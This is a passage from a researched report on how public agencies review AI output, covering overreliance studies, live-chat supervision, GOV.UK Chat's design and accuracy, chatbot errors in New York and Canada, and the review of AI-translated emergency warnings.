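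The researchers then compared the accuracy of separate groups of people on the 280 difficult sentences. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI system's output.

- With search results and selected quotations only, people were right 79.3% of the time when the AI system's hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could easily be chance.
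- With the quotations, reasoning and verdict together, people were right about 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than the unaided group when it was wrong.
- With the verdict and a confidence score, people also did significantly worse when the verdict was wrong. With the verdict alone the drop was not quite statistically significant.
- With two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", people showed no overreliance but gained nothing either.

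Evidence alone was the only display that helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. Because it does almost no harm, the break-even formula implies that it would be worth using even with a fairly unreliable assistant. The researchers warned all the assisted groups that the AI's output could be misleading, but those who saw the full reasoning still followed it too often.

Showing people two possible answers had a weaker effect. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was unsure. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. Some people also saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage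 points when the model's top answer was correct. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

People in this study improved mostly by adopting the model's correct answers and seldom corrected its mistakes. They were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of all questions, so even a perfect choice between their answers and the model's would have added at most 8.9 percentage points to the model's accuracy. The participants were members of the public answering specialist questions. A benefits officer should know more than the model about a particular client, so review could help more in that setting.

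Neither study tested public employees, and one researcher, Rishub Jain, led both, so they are not fully independent. Still, the results suggest a simple change to the screens that agencies give their staff. A call-centre tool could show the paragraph from the fee schedule first, with the drafted answer below it or hidden until the agent clicks. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. This may take too long for a phone agent, but it seems reasonable for a caseworker deciding whether to stop someone's benefits.

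Gosciak and colleagues likewise recommend showing the exact words of the policy and are testing whether this improves accuracy. They warn that showing the words works only if staff have the time and motivation to read them.

### Do reviewers get better with practice?

In a later round of the DeepMind study, showing evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy. The people judging the sentences had more practice by then, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Seeing the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, now made them less accurate than working alone. An agency that picks a display for new staff should therefore test it again after a year, because experienced staff may do better with less help.

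Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) expect practice with AI to have the opposite effect. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that people who rely on automation for long periods lose the skills they need to supervise it. The idea goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators of automated plants got little practice at the tasks they would have to take over in an emergency. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who have to approve one AI action after another stop paying attention to the actions.

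These claims are compatible with the DeepMind results, because the people in that study practised judging facts, often without help, while a clerk who spends two years approving drafts mainly practises approving them. However, the claims come from a position paper that takes much of its evidence from programming, aviation and essay writing. Nobody in the caseworker experiment used the tool long enough to lose a skill.

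Mitchell and colleagues recommend countering the loss of skill by rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue, and adding pauses at important decisions. An agency could also have staff answer some questions without AI each week. This would keep them in practice and give the agency an up-to-date figure for *a*, their accuracy without help.

### Supervising live chats at Alibaba

An employee can also supervise an AI agent while it talks to the customer, and step in when something goes wrong. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised field experiment with this arrangement on Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, 302 customer service workers supervised an AI agent on standardised enquiries and handled all other chats themselves. Another 345 workers handled all their chats without the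 agent. The two groups dealt with 680,676 chats during the study, of which 5.8% were suitable for the AI.

Customers saw the AI's messages immediately, so the worker could not review them first. The worker could watch the conversation and take over at any time. A monitoring program also passed chats to the worker when the AI couldn't solve the problem or the customer seemed frustrated.

Chats suitable for the AI became 16.8% shorter, but their average customer rating fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days didn't change significantly. Workers' other chats became slightly shorter and got slightly higher ratings, probably because the AI had reduced their workload. Across all chats, average duration fell by 3.2% and quality didn't change significantly.

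Repeat contacts are a limited measure of accuracy, because a customer who believes a wrong answer may not come back. Also, only 17% of chats received a rating. The experiment is therefore good evidence about speed and satisfaction, but not about how many wrong answers the supervisors stopped.

The researchers also compared the chats that the AI began with similar ones that workers had handled from the start:

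| What happened | Share of the AI's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program passed on a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Program passed on a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | −64.6% | No significant change | −0.86 |

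Workers could rescue a chat when the AI had simply reached its limits. They did much worse with customers who were already angry, replying more slowly, writing less and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues conclude that people need to step in before the customer loses patience.

That advice is sensible, but the table makes the case look stronger than it is. Alibaba's program picked out conversations that were going badly, and some of those would have gone badly with a person as well. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics but couldn't match them on how angry a customer would become.

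Workers who appeared to make little effort with an angry customer may have been responding to how they were paid as much as to the customer's mood. Alibaba multiplied workers' pay for ordinary chats by a quality bonus, but its pay for AI-suitable chats depended on how many they handled. A public agency that counts closed cases and ignores quality would give its reviewers a similar reason to hurry.

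### Can an agency save time and keep real oversight?

Relins and Birks, two researchers at the University of Leeds, argue that it can't, at least for many tasks that agencies now give to general-purpose AI. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), they make the argument about policing but expect the same problem in other public services. It has four steps:

1. Older AI tools do one narrow job, such as estimating the chance that two photographs show the same person. The officer adds knowledge that the tool lacks and makes the decision, without having to redo the tool's work.
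2. A language model that summarises evidence or assesses a risk does the officer's own analysis.
3. To find an error in that analysis, the officer must already know the right answer or work it out independently.
4. An officer who knows the answer doesn't need the AI, and one who works it out has repeated the task that the AI was meant to save.

Agencies therefore save time only to the extent that they relax oversight. Relins and Birks call the promise of both time savings and oversight "incoherent", and recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have tested it on specific police tasks. They also doubt that agencies can solve the problem by reserving careful review for high-stakes uses, because an officer may summarise an incident as routine paperwork and a supervisor may later use the summary to decide whether a child needs protection.

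The caseworker experiment supports part of this. Suggestions saved caseworkers almost no time, with a median of about 37 seconds per question compared with 38 seconds without them. Caseworkers also provided little oversight, correcting few of the wrong suggestions. Yet their accuracy rose by 27 points with the best chatbots.

Relins and Birks treat saved time as the main benefit of AI, and their fourth step overlooks people who don't know the answer and wouldn't find it in the time they have. On hard questions, caseworkers got 22% right alone and 68% right with a correct suggestion, so the AI was not redundant for them. However, this improvement came from good suggestions rather than good review, because the caseworkers would have followed poor suggestions too.

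The Alibaba results fit better with what Relins and Birks would predict. The large time savings came from chats in which no worker stepped in. When a worker took over, the chat lasted longer than if a person had handled it from the start. A longer chat doesn't necessarily take more staff time, though, because a worker can handle several chats at once.

But their third step is too strong as a general rule. Checking a fee in a draft against a linked paragraph is much quicker than finding the fee. The DeepMind results also show that people can use an AI system's evidence without adopting its mistakes. For checks like the fee example, an agency can plausibly save time and still catch errors.

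The argument is much harder to answer for a summary of a long case file, because a reviewer has to read the whole file to confirm that the summary has left nothing out. The two Brazilian offices reviewed every AI-assisted document and still got faster, but they didn't report how many errors their reviewers caught, so they could have saved time because checking was easy or because it was superficial. An agency that wants to claim that it saves time and still catches errors should time the whole task, including the review, and plant some errors during the same test.

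## What protects residents when a customer-service chatbot answers without review?

Agencies most readily let AI answer the public without human review when the work is customer service, because they receive many questions, most of the information is already public, and many mistakes are easy to correct. For example, a driver who is given the wrong opening hours can come back the next day.

Checking every answer before release would also take a lot of staff. Nardi (2025), in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, reports that people asked the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot more than 18 million questions in nearly six years. At two minutes per answer, checking would have taken about 280 hours of staff time every day. Smaller services could find enough staff, but checking would make their answers too slow. Britain's GOV.UK Chat took about 300 questions a day in its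 first seven weeks, and one or two employees could have checked the answers. But it answers in about eleven seconds, at any hour, and people would have little reason to use it if they had to wait for an office to open.

The case for skipping review fails when an answer contains a deadline, a fee or an eligibility rule. Someone who relies on the wrong deadline may lose the right to appeal. Someone who is wrongly told they don't qualify for a benefit may never apply, which leaves the agency with no application in which to notice the mistake. People type these questions into the same box as questions about opening hours, so an agency that stops reviewing the easy answers also stops reviewing these, unless it blocks or redirects the questions.

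### How GOV.UK Chat answers a question

The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built GOV.UK Chat and now runs it on Anthropic's Claude models. Its engineers describe the parts in Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). A question goes through roughly these stages:

1. Before anyone asks anything, software filters the pages of GOV.UK. It favours current, authoritative guidance and removes pages that contain personal information. It then splits the remaining pages into sections and keeps the headings, so that a rule for Scotland, for example, stays under a heading that mentions Scotland.
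2. A first guardrail blocks inappropriate questions.
3. The model sorts the question by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or something that GOV.UK guidance can answer. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it. If it is out of scope, the chatbot declines.
4. A search program finds sections with a similar meaning to the question and ranks them, partly by how current they are.
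5. The model writes an answer from those sections and cites the pages. If GOV.UK covers only part of the question, it gives a partial answer.
6. A second guardrail checks the answer and can block it.
7. The user sees the answer with links to the source pages.

Automated monitoring then flags possible problems in live conversations for a person to review after release.

The clarifying questions resulted from the first pilot, in which some people got no answer because the chatbot couldn't confidently answer their questions as phrased. Asking "Do you mean the basic or the new State Pension?" is better than guessing or refusing to answer.

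Restricting the chatbot's sources prevents it from repeating an out-of-date forum post, but also limits what it can answer. The chatbot doesn't use the detailed manuals of HMRC, Britain's tax authority, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). It may therefore be unable to answer some tax questions fully. According to the consumer organisation Which?, the chatbot also offers no translation because the government can't yet guarantee accurate translations. This is cautious, but it leaves people who read little English without an answer from the chatbot.

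### What did the pilots measure?

Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots the government ran. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app. Staff scored 1,084 questions and answers from the web pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app.

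Accuracy rose from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90% on the latest. The answer rate, meaning the share of in-scope questions that the chatbot answers at all, was 88%. If the 90% applies to the questions it answered, 1,000 in-scope questions would turn out like this:

| Result | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| An answer that meets the accuracy standard | 792 |
| An answer that falls short | 88 |
| No answer | 120 |

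Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the 88 that fail are incomplete rather than invented. However, an incomplete answer can do as much harm as a false one if it leaves out an exception that applies to the reader.

The published results don't sort the failures by how much harm they could do, which is what a resident would most want to know. If one in ten of the inadequate answers could make someone lose money or a right, that would be about nine in every 1,000 questions, or roughly 130 of the first 15,000 after launch, assuming all of those were in scope.

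The answer rate and the accuracy score need to appear together, because a chatbot can raise one by lowering the other. It could score very high on accuracy by answering only simple questions, such as those about bank holidays. Partial answers probably raise the answer rate but may lower the accuracy score if the standard requires completeness. The Government Digital Service prefers a partial answer that acknowledges the gap, or no answer, to a misleading one. That seems right, provided the user can tell that the answer is partial.

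Subject experts and a second language model produce the accuracy score. The experts read some answers, and the model marks others against answers already known to be correct. Automated marking makes it practical to test every change to the system, but the marking model may make some of the same mistakes as the model it marks. The government hasn't published separate scores for the two methods, which would show how well they agree.

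The other pilot results are less useful for judging accuracy. In a survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful, but the figure seems to come from only 45 responses, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. People can also find a wrong answer useful until they act on it. The guardrails stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response. That is a good security result, but most residents ask honest questions, and the risk for them is a plausible answer that contains a mistake.

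### GOV.UK Chat since the pilots

The chatbot has moved from trial to public service since the March report. App users got access on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and the official launch followed on 14 May, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The team reported that the chatbot performed as well as in the recent pilot. The app had 563,000 registered users that month, all of whom can opt in to the chatbot, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

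In May, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which publishes tax guidance, asked the GOV.UK chatbot a series of common tax questions and described the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest is below the £10,000 of savings income at which someone must register for a tax return, and mentioned that other factors might still require one.

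The chatbot wrongly answered that giving a house to a sister would not trigger capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, which can produce a large bill. Neither guardrail blocked the answer. They can block rude or dangerous answers fairly easily, but blocking this one would have required checking it against the tax rule.

Another question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back a winter fuel payment. The chatbot's answer began with a confident no. But repayment depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so someone with that pension and £3,000 of other taxable income would have to pay. The chatbot then suggested checking total income and linked to the right page, but a reader might well have stopped at "no". If the answer had opened with the condition, a hurried reader would at least have seen it.

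LITRG concluded that the chatbot was less than 90% accurate on tax, but it gave no figure and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's. Both results could be right, because the government's score covers all topics and a good average could hide poor results on tax. That is a reason to publish scores by topic.

A reporter at Which? found that the chatbot was inconsistent about which questions it refused. It refused three times to explain how to reduce inheritance tax, even after the question was reworded. The third time, it displayed a message that the response hadn't met the content guidelines, which suggests that the second guardrail had blocked a finished answer. Yet the same chatbot told a pensioner that they owed nothing. A rule against giving advice is hard to enforce when the answer to an ordinary factual question depends on the person's circumstances.

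The reporter also asked about tax on rental income. The answer correctly gave the £1,000 allowance and the registration deadline, but left out that a landlord must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses. An assessor who sees an incomplete answer like this should catch it under the accuracy standard.

### Do warnings and links work?

New users of GOV.UK Chat see three screens before their first question. These explain what the chatbot covers, warn that AI can make mistakes, and describe how the government uses the conversation, according to Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). Trust in GOV.UK can still make people less likely to check the answers. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

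Links to sources are more useful than a general warning because they give the user something specific to check. Pilot participants appreciated them, but the published findings don't include how many people clicked. If hardly anyone opens the sources, the links mostly protect the agency rather than residents. An agency could easily measure how often people click, and compare the rates for answers about eligibility and answers about office addresses.

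The chatbot uses earlier questions to interpret each new one. The official guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), recommends that users clear the chat before changing the subject because this makes answers more accurate. Many people won't know to do this, so ideally the software would detect a change of subject itself.

### Would a general chatbot do as well?

Residents can already ask ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude about government services. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, tested general models on more than 22,000 synthetic "citizen queries", such as how to apply for Universal Credit. It compared responses from models including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o with authoritative answers from GOV.UK.

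The models were generally accurate, but all of them varied a great deal, and some answers were badly wrong. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could have sent someone to court unnecessarily. Qwen3-32B's answer to a pregnant woman was that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. GPT-OSS-20B was wrong about who can claim Guardian's Allowance for a child whose parents have died. These three are small models that anyone can download. Most residents use larger ones, and the models in the test are no longer the newest, so the examples are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens now.

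Claude 4.5 Haiku gave very wordy answers, but when the researchers made models answer more briefly, factual accuracy fell. Government websites aim for short answers, so an agency designing its own tool should check the accuracy of the short answers residents will see, not of longer versions.

The Open Data Institute recommends keeping answers close to official sources, as GOV.UK Chat does. The institute's test doesn't show how much this would help, because it compared models with one another and not with a version restricted to official pages. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but doesn't give the assistants' scores.

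### AskCA's volunteers and experts

California is testing AskCA, its statewide assistant, with users, while subject experts from across state government help improve the accuracy of its answers. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom reports that the team first tried the prototype with more than 140 wildfire survivors and recovery leaders, a dozen job seekers and more than 100 other users. In September 2026 it invited adult residents to sign up as volunteer testers.

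Volunteers and experts can each find problems that the other group would miss. A volunteer can report that an answer was confusing, but someone asking about disaster aid usually doesn't know the rules and so can't report that the answer was wrong. An expert knows the rules but may not think to ask a question the way someone who has just lost their house would. It would be most useful to have experts score the answers to volunteers' real questions.

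Two outside partners, U.S. Digital Response and Stanford's RegLab, help measure AskCA's performance. The September announcement includes no accuracy score or answer rate, and no score that AskCA must reach before a wider launch. The state planned to open one feature, which matches a person's résumé to state jobs, to everyone on 30 September. Releasing this feature first makes sense because a poor job match usually does less harm than a wrong answer about disaster aid.

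Other governments have published some of the missing information. Maricopa County, Arizona, tried 11,000 prompts on its chatbot, Mari, before launching it in June 2026 (Quinlan, 2026, *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension*). Residents had asked only slightly more questions, about 12,000, by the end of August, but the article doesn't include the county's pass rate. Canada's AI Answers, a trial chatbot for federal websites, scored 94%, 95% and 96.7% in three successive trials (Canada.ca, 2025). Experts evaluated about 2,400 of its 7,851 questions (30%). Separate scores from 800 of the questions were 95% for English and 94% for French (Canadian Digital Service, 2025). An agency needs separate scores like these before it offers a second language. The Canadian and British scores aren't directly comparable, because the assessors may have used different standards.

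AskCA will also have to help people who don't know which service they need, which is harder than answering a clear question. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on this task, using 3,971 real services from the Indiana directory of 211, a telephone referral service whose California branch is one of AskCA's partners. The models talked to simulated users, searched the directory and chose services. The best model, Qwen3.7-Max, chose exactly the right services in 67.5% of 240 conversations.

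That model succeeded in 82.5% of cases where a service matched the user's first request. It succeeded in only 52.5% of cases where nothing matched and it had to ask whether the user would accept an alternative, such as a different day. Its success rate fell to 41.7% with users who contradicted themselves, although the users gave the correct fact if asked. People in a crisis often give muddled accounts, so testing a chatbot with tidy, rehearsed questions would make it look better than it is.

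### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow local rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to give trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, found that it was recommending illegal conduct. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the chatbot answered that employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

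In these examples, someone other than the person asking loses money. An employer who believes the chatbot's answer about tips has no reason to complain, and the waiter who loses the tips never saw the answer. An agency that waits for users to complain would therefore not hear about these errors.

Then-mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city made its warnings more prominent and told people not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, the chatbot answered yes. The same question could also produce different answers, so testing each question once wouldn't have been enough.

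The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. It stayed online until early February 2026, about 22 months after the first report, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and removed it as part of a search for savings. Building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

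MyCity had official sources, links and a warning, as GOV.UK Chat does, but it had no test that could have stopped its launch. If the city's lawyers had written fifty questions about wages, tips, cash and housing, with the correct answers, and someone had tried them on the chatbot before launch, these errors would very probably have appeared. The city also had no effective rule for switching the chatbot off. An agency could set one in advance, such as withdrawing a whole topic as soon as staff confirm that one answer recommended breaking the law.

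### Canada's tax chatbot and its human colleagues

The Canada Revenue Agency launched its chatbot, Charlie, in 2020. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) reports that Charlie was rule-based when auditors tested it, so it followed set rules instead of composing new text as a language model does. For an audit published in October 2025, Canada's Auditor General, Karen Hogan, tested Charlie and had staff phone the agency's call centres with general questions. The Auditor General's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* gives the results for the calls, and Nardi quotes the results for the chatbots.

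| Who answered | Size of test | Accurate | Complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human agents, individual taxes | 167 calls across the three topics | 17% | 17% |
| Human agents, benefits | (same calls) | 56% | 33% |
| Human agents, business taxes | (same calls) | 54% | 31% |
| Charlie | 6 questions | 2 of 6 | Not scored |
| Other public AI chatbots | 6 questions | 5 of 6 | Not scored |

Six questions are far too few to measure a chatbot's accuracy, since two correct answers out of six would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 4% to 78%. The agency itself told Parliament that Charlie's measured accuracy had been 70% for a period, which is better evidence that the chatbot was weak.

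The results for human agents suggest that speaking to a person is not necessarily safer. Callers who chose an agent waited about 31 minutes on average, and those with a question about individual taxes then had roughly a one-in-six chance of an accurate answer. If a chatbot really is right 90% of the time, many of those callers would be better off using it, even if nobody reviews its answers. An agency should compare its chatbot with the service people would otherwise get.

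Accuracy scores also depend on who does the measuring. The agency's reviewers had given its call centres 94%, according to Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), while the auditors, who asked general questions, found between 17% and 56%. The agency attributed the gap to the type of question, since about 80% of calls concern a particular taxpayer's file. That can't be the whole explanation if the 94% covers all the reviewed calls, as the agency's briefing notes suggest. Even if every call about a file had been perfect, the general calls would have needed to score 70% to produce that average. The agency's reviewers were therefore probably more lenient than the auditors.

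Accuracy counted for less than 9% of an agent's performance score, so agents had little incentive to look up an answer they weren't sure of. The agency has promised to give accuracy and completeness more weight.

Nardi reports that the agency upgraded Charlie to generative AI in November 2025. The agency's notes suggest, however, that a generative version was already running in some form, and that the November change expanded its material from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000. Accuracy was about 90% in tests before release. When asked how many questions the new version had answered correctly, the agency said it couldn't determine the exact number without reviewing every transcript.

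That is true of the exact number, but an estimate is enough. If experts scored 400 randomly chosen answers and found 90% of them correct, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. No independent reviewer regularly scored Charlie's answers to real questions. Human agents' answers to general enquiries weren't scored this way either, despite more than 100,000 internal reviews a year.

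### Handing a question over to a person

A chatbot that can't answer a question should be able to pass it to someone who can. GOV.UK Chat doesn't yet do this. Some people in the pilots wanted an adviser with access to their personal information, and the Government Digital Service is working on a way to connect users to the right department's staff without leaving the chat. Until then, users have to find the department's helpline themselves.

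Users of HMRC's separate tax chatbot can already move to a webchat with an adviser on some subjects. In Canada, the tax chatbot works at any hour on the agency's public pages, but live agents chat only with people who have signed in to their tax account, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services*. Someone who can't sign in would have to reach staff another way, such as by phone.

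A handover button doesn't help people who see no reason to doubt a wrong answer, like the brother who was told that his gift is tax-free. An agency could catch some of these cases by having the chatbot offer human help on certain subjects, whether or not the user has doubts. For example, whenever an answer would tell someone that they don't qualify, owe nothing or have missed a deadline, the chatbot could first show the official rule and offer to have a staff member confirm the answer. The agency should make this offer early, because workers in the Alibaba experiment did badly with customers who were already frustrated.

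This would send more people to staff, and the Canadian call centres show the problems that too few staff can cause. The staff member who takes over also needs the conversation so far, the official page and enough training to improve on the chatbot's answer. Without these, the resident waits half an hour for an answer that may be worse than the chatbot's.

### Chatbots that will do more than answer

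Several governments plan to expand what their chatbots do. The Government Digital Service has scheduled a new version of GOV.UK Chat for March 2027. It will work out an answer in several steps and show the first part before the rest is ready. Users liked the early display in testing because it felt faster. But the second guardrail currently checks a complete answer, so the team will have to redesign some of its checks. Early display could also make the winter fuel problem worse, because a user could read "no" and close the app before the condition appeared.

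The US federal government launched America.gov on 29 September 2026, with Google as a technology partner. The site answers questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility using more than 29,000 official sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). For now it only provides information, but the government plans to add forms, applications and renewals from 2027.

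Once a chatbot can submit forms, residents no longer have a chance to check the official page before acting on an answer. A wrong income figure would go straight into an application. Residents can still review the application if the software shows the completed form, marks each entry the AI supplied and waits for confirmation. They can easily check their own address and income, but not whether the chatbot chose the right form.

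## Why does emergency work leave less room for review?

Emergencies leave less time to check an AI system's answer or warning, and the staff who could check it are busiest then. Someone leaving home ahead of a wildfire may have only minutes, while a driver who doubts a chatbot's answer about a licence can usually wait for an employee to confirm it. Legal risk categories don't add time for review, although US federal agencies must presume that AI in safety-critical emergency functions is high-impact, and EU law treats systems that sort emergency calls as high-risk.

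Some emergency tasks leave plenty of time for review, so an agency needs to consider each separately. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Task | Time for review | People one error reaches | Can the agency take it back? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency calls | Seconds | The caller and anyone with them | Seldom in time |
| Non-emergency calls | None before the caller hears the answer | One caller, or many if the mistake recurs | Usually, unless the call was really an emergency |
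| Drafting a warning | Minutes for a fire or tornado, hours for a hurricane | Everyone in the alert area | A correction can follow, but some people will already have acted |
| Translating a warning | Whatever remains after drafting | Everyone who relies on that language | As above, but staff may never notice the error |
| Answering questions during a fire or flood | None for each answer | Everyone who asks | No, if the agency doesn't know who asked |
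| Summarising reports for commanders | Minutes | Crews and the people they are trying to help | By radio, until crews act on it |
| Paperwork afterwards | Hours or days | Usually one case | Yes, until a court or insurer relies on it |

The American standard is to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds, according to the Austin Office of the City Auditor's *911 Call Taking During High Demand* (2024). An employee couldn't review an AI's replies at that pace, and most centres that use AI keep it off the 911 line. California's emergency office uses Claude for software patching, which is unlike any of the work in the table.

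### Checking a warning too little or for too long

An AI-drafted alert that names the wrong road could send a whole neighbourhood along it if nobody checks the alert first. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (2026) reports that most commercial navigation services returned routes through areas they had been set to avoid, which could include an active fire.

The agency would have almost no time to stop the alert once an official released it. *AWARE* (2025), a paper on warning systems that work offline, cites trials in which phones typically received alerts within seconds. US rules also require phones to match the target area to within about a tenth of a mile, so if someone draws the wrong area, the alert will go to the wrong people.

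Holding a warning for review can do as much harm as sending one with a mistake. Suppose one AI-drafted warning in fifty contains a dangerous mistake, and a reviewer catches half of those mistakes. Out of 1,000 warnings, the reviewer corrects ten and delays all 1,000. A ten-minute delay does very little harm when a hurricane is two days away, so the review is clearly worth it. But if a tornado is ten minutes away, that delay uses up all the time people had to take shelter.

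People who don't read English may wait much longer than ten minutes. *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that most phone alerts sent by state and local authorities between December 2019 and December 2024 were in English only. These alerts can include evacuation orders. An agency that rejects AI translation because it can't check every message should compare the risk of a bad translation with the risk of sending none.

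Pre-approved templates partly avoid the conflict between speed and careful review. For example, lawyers, fire officers and translators can check the fixed words in "Wildfire near [place]. Leave now by [road]" months ahead. During a fire, an official should need well under a minute to check the place and road against the map.

That official should be a named person. The federal alert system already accepts messages only from authorised originators, so agencies have an obvious point at which to require approval. The official's screen should show the draft alongside the alert area, the fire's latest position and the road closures.

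Templates work badly for events nobody planned for, such as a dam failing during a wildfire. An official would probably do better then to write two plain sentences than to edit an AI draft. According to GAO, phone companies must support template alerts in English and 14 other languages, but only from 2028.

### Translated weather warnings

In 1987 a tornado killed or injured 151 of the 183 residents of Saragosa, Texas, many of whom spoke only Spanish. The town's Spanish-language radio station broadcast the warning, but the literal translation failed because "warning" had no Spanish equivalent, according to Yoksoulian (2026) in *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings*. Even a timely translation can fail to tell people to take shelter.

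The US National Weather Service now uses AI to translate forecasts and warnings. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agency trained the system with LILT, a translation company. In a nine-month pilot, bilingual forecasters in Puerto Rico corrected the AI's drafts of hurricane products. They then had one hour to review each finished translation before the software published it.

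The system stored every sentence a person had verified and reused it whenever the same English sentence recurred, so forecasters could concentrate on the new sentences. A public hurricane advisory had taken them 45 minutes to an hour to translate by hand, and by 2023 it took five to seven minutes. The university's announcement attributes that time to the AI system, but in the paper it is the forecasters' own working time with the tool. This is encouraging because people can stay involved in a translation that takes only a few minutes.

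LILT's language specialists also checked the wording in advance. They removed more than 9,000 inconsistencies and similar problems from about 44,000 sentences of past translations. They found that the Puerto Rican forecasters' word for thunderstorm, "tronada", was unfamiliar to Cubans and Mexicans, so the national system uses "tormenta eléctrica" instead. A reviewer in San Juan could have approved "tronada" without noticing the problem.

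Urgent warnings leave the least time for review, and the Weather Service can send their text straight to the model with no human review. The Spanish model scored 95% for accuracy in 2022 and 99% in 2023, but this score measures how well its suggested words matched the forecasters' edits. LILT doesn't calculate it for translations that nobody edits, so the published scores don't cover warnings sent this way.

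The agency has added another check for those translations, in which a second AI system, without the weather training, translates each one back into English. Software then scores how closely the result matches the original. According to Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2026) in *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program*, the scores show staff which products and languages need more training. Neither the paper nor this poster describes a low score holding back a warning.

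Checking a translation with a separate model is better than having a chatbot check its own, the fallback that San José calls "suboptimal". But the scores would be a poor way to decide which warnings to stop. In one example, the Spanish for "Tropical Weather Outlook" was identical to the human translation. When translated back into English, it became "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics" and scored 6.6 out of 100 on a measure where anything under 15 is bad. That measure counts matching strings of words, so it works badly on short phrases. A measure based on meaning rated the same translation as good.

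Readers can also give a translation a thumbs-down, which sends it to a person for correction. This process is slow during a storm, though the corrections are useful for the next one. Each translation carries a disclaimer that it may contain errors and that the English text "is always the authorized version", which doesn't help someone who can't read English.

GAO found that the Weather Service had set no measurable performance goals for its AI translation project. Agency officials and others told GAO that people needed to review the translations, according to MeriTalk. But officials at two regional offices said that only AI could translate effectively in real time, Smart Cities Dive reports. These views are compatible if people review sentences before the storm and check a sample of the urgent translations afterwards.

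The project also showed what can happen without a manual fallback. According to The Banner, the AI had replaced manual translations that the agency considered unsustainable. In April 2025 LILT's contract lapsed and the translations stopped. Eos' *Weather Alert Translations on Hold Until Further Notice* (2025) quotes a later notice that the translations should be working again by 28 April. A software failure would have had the same effect. An agency could prepare for both by keeping its own copy of the approved translations in a form that staff can use without the vendor.

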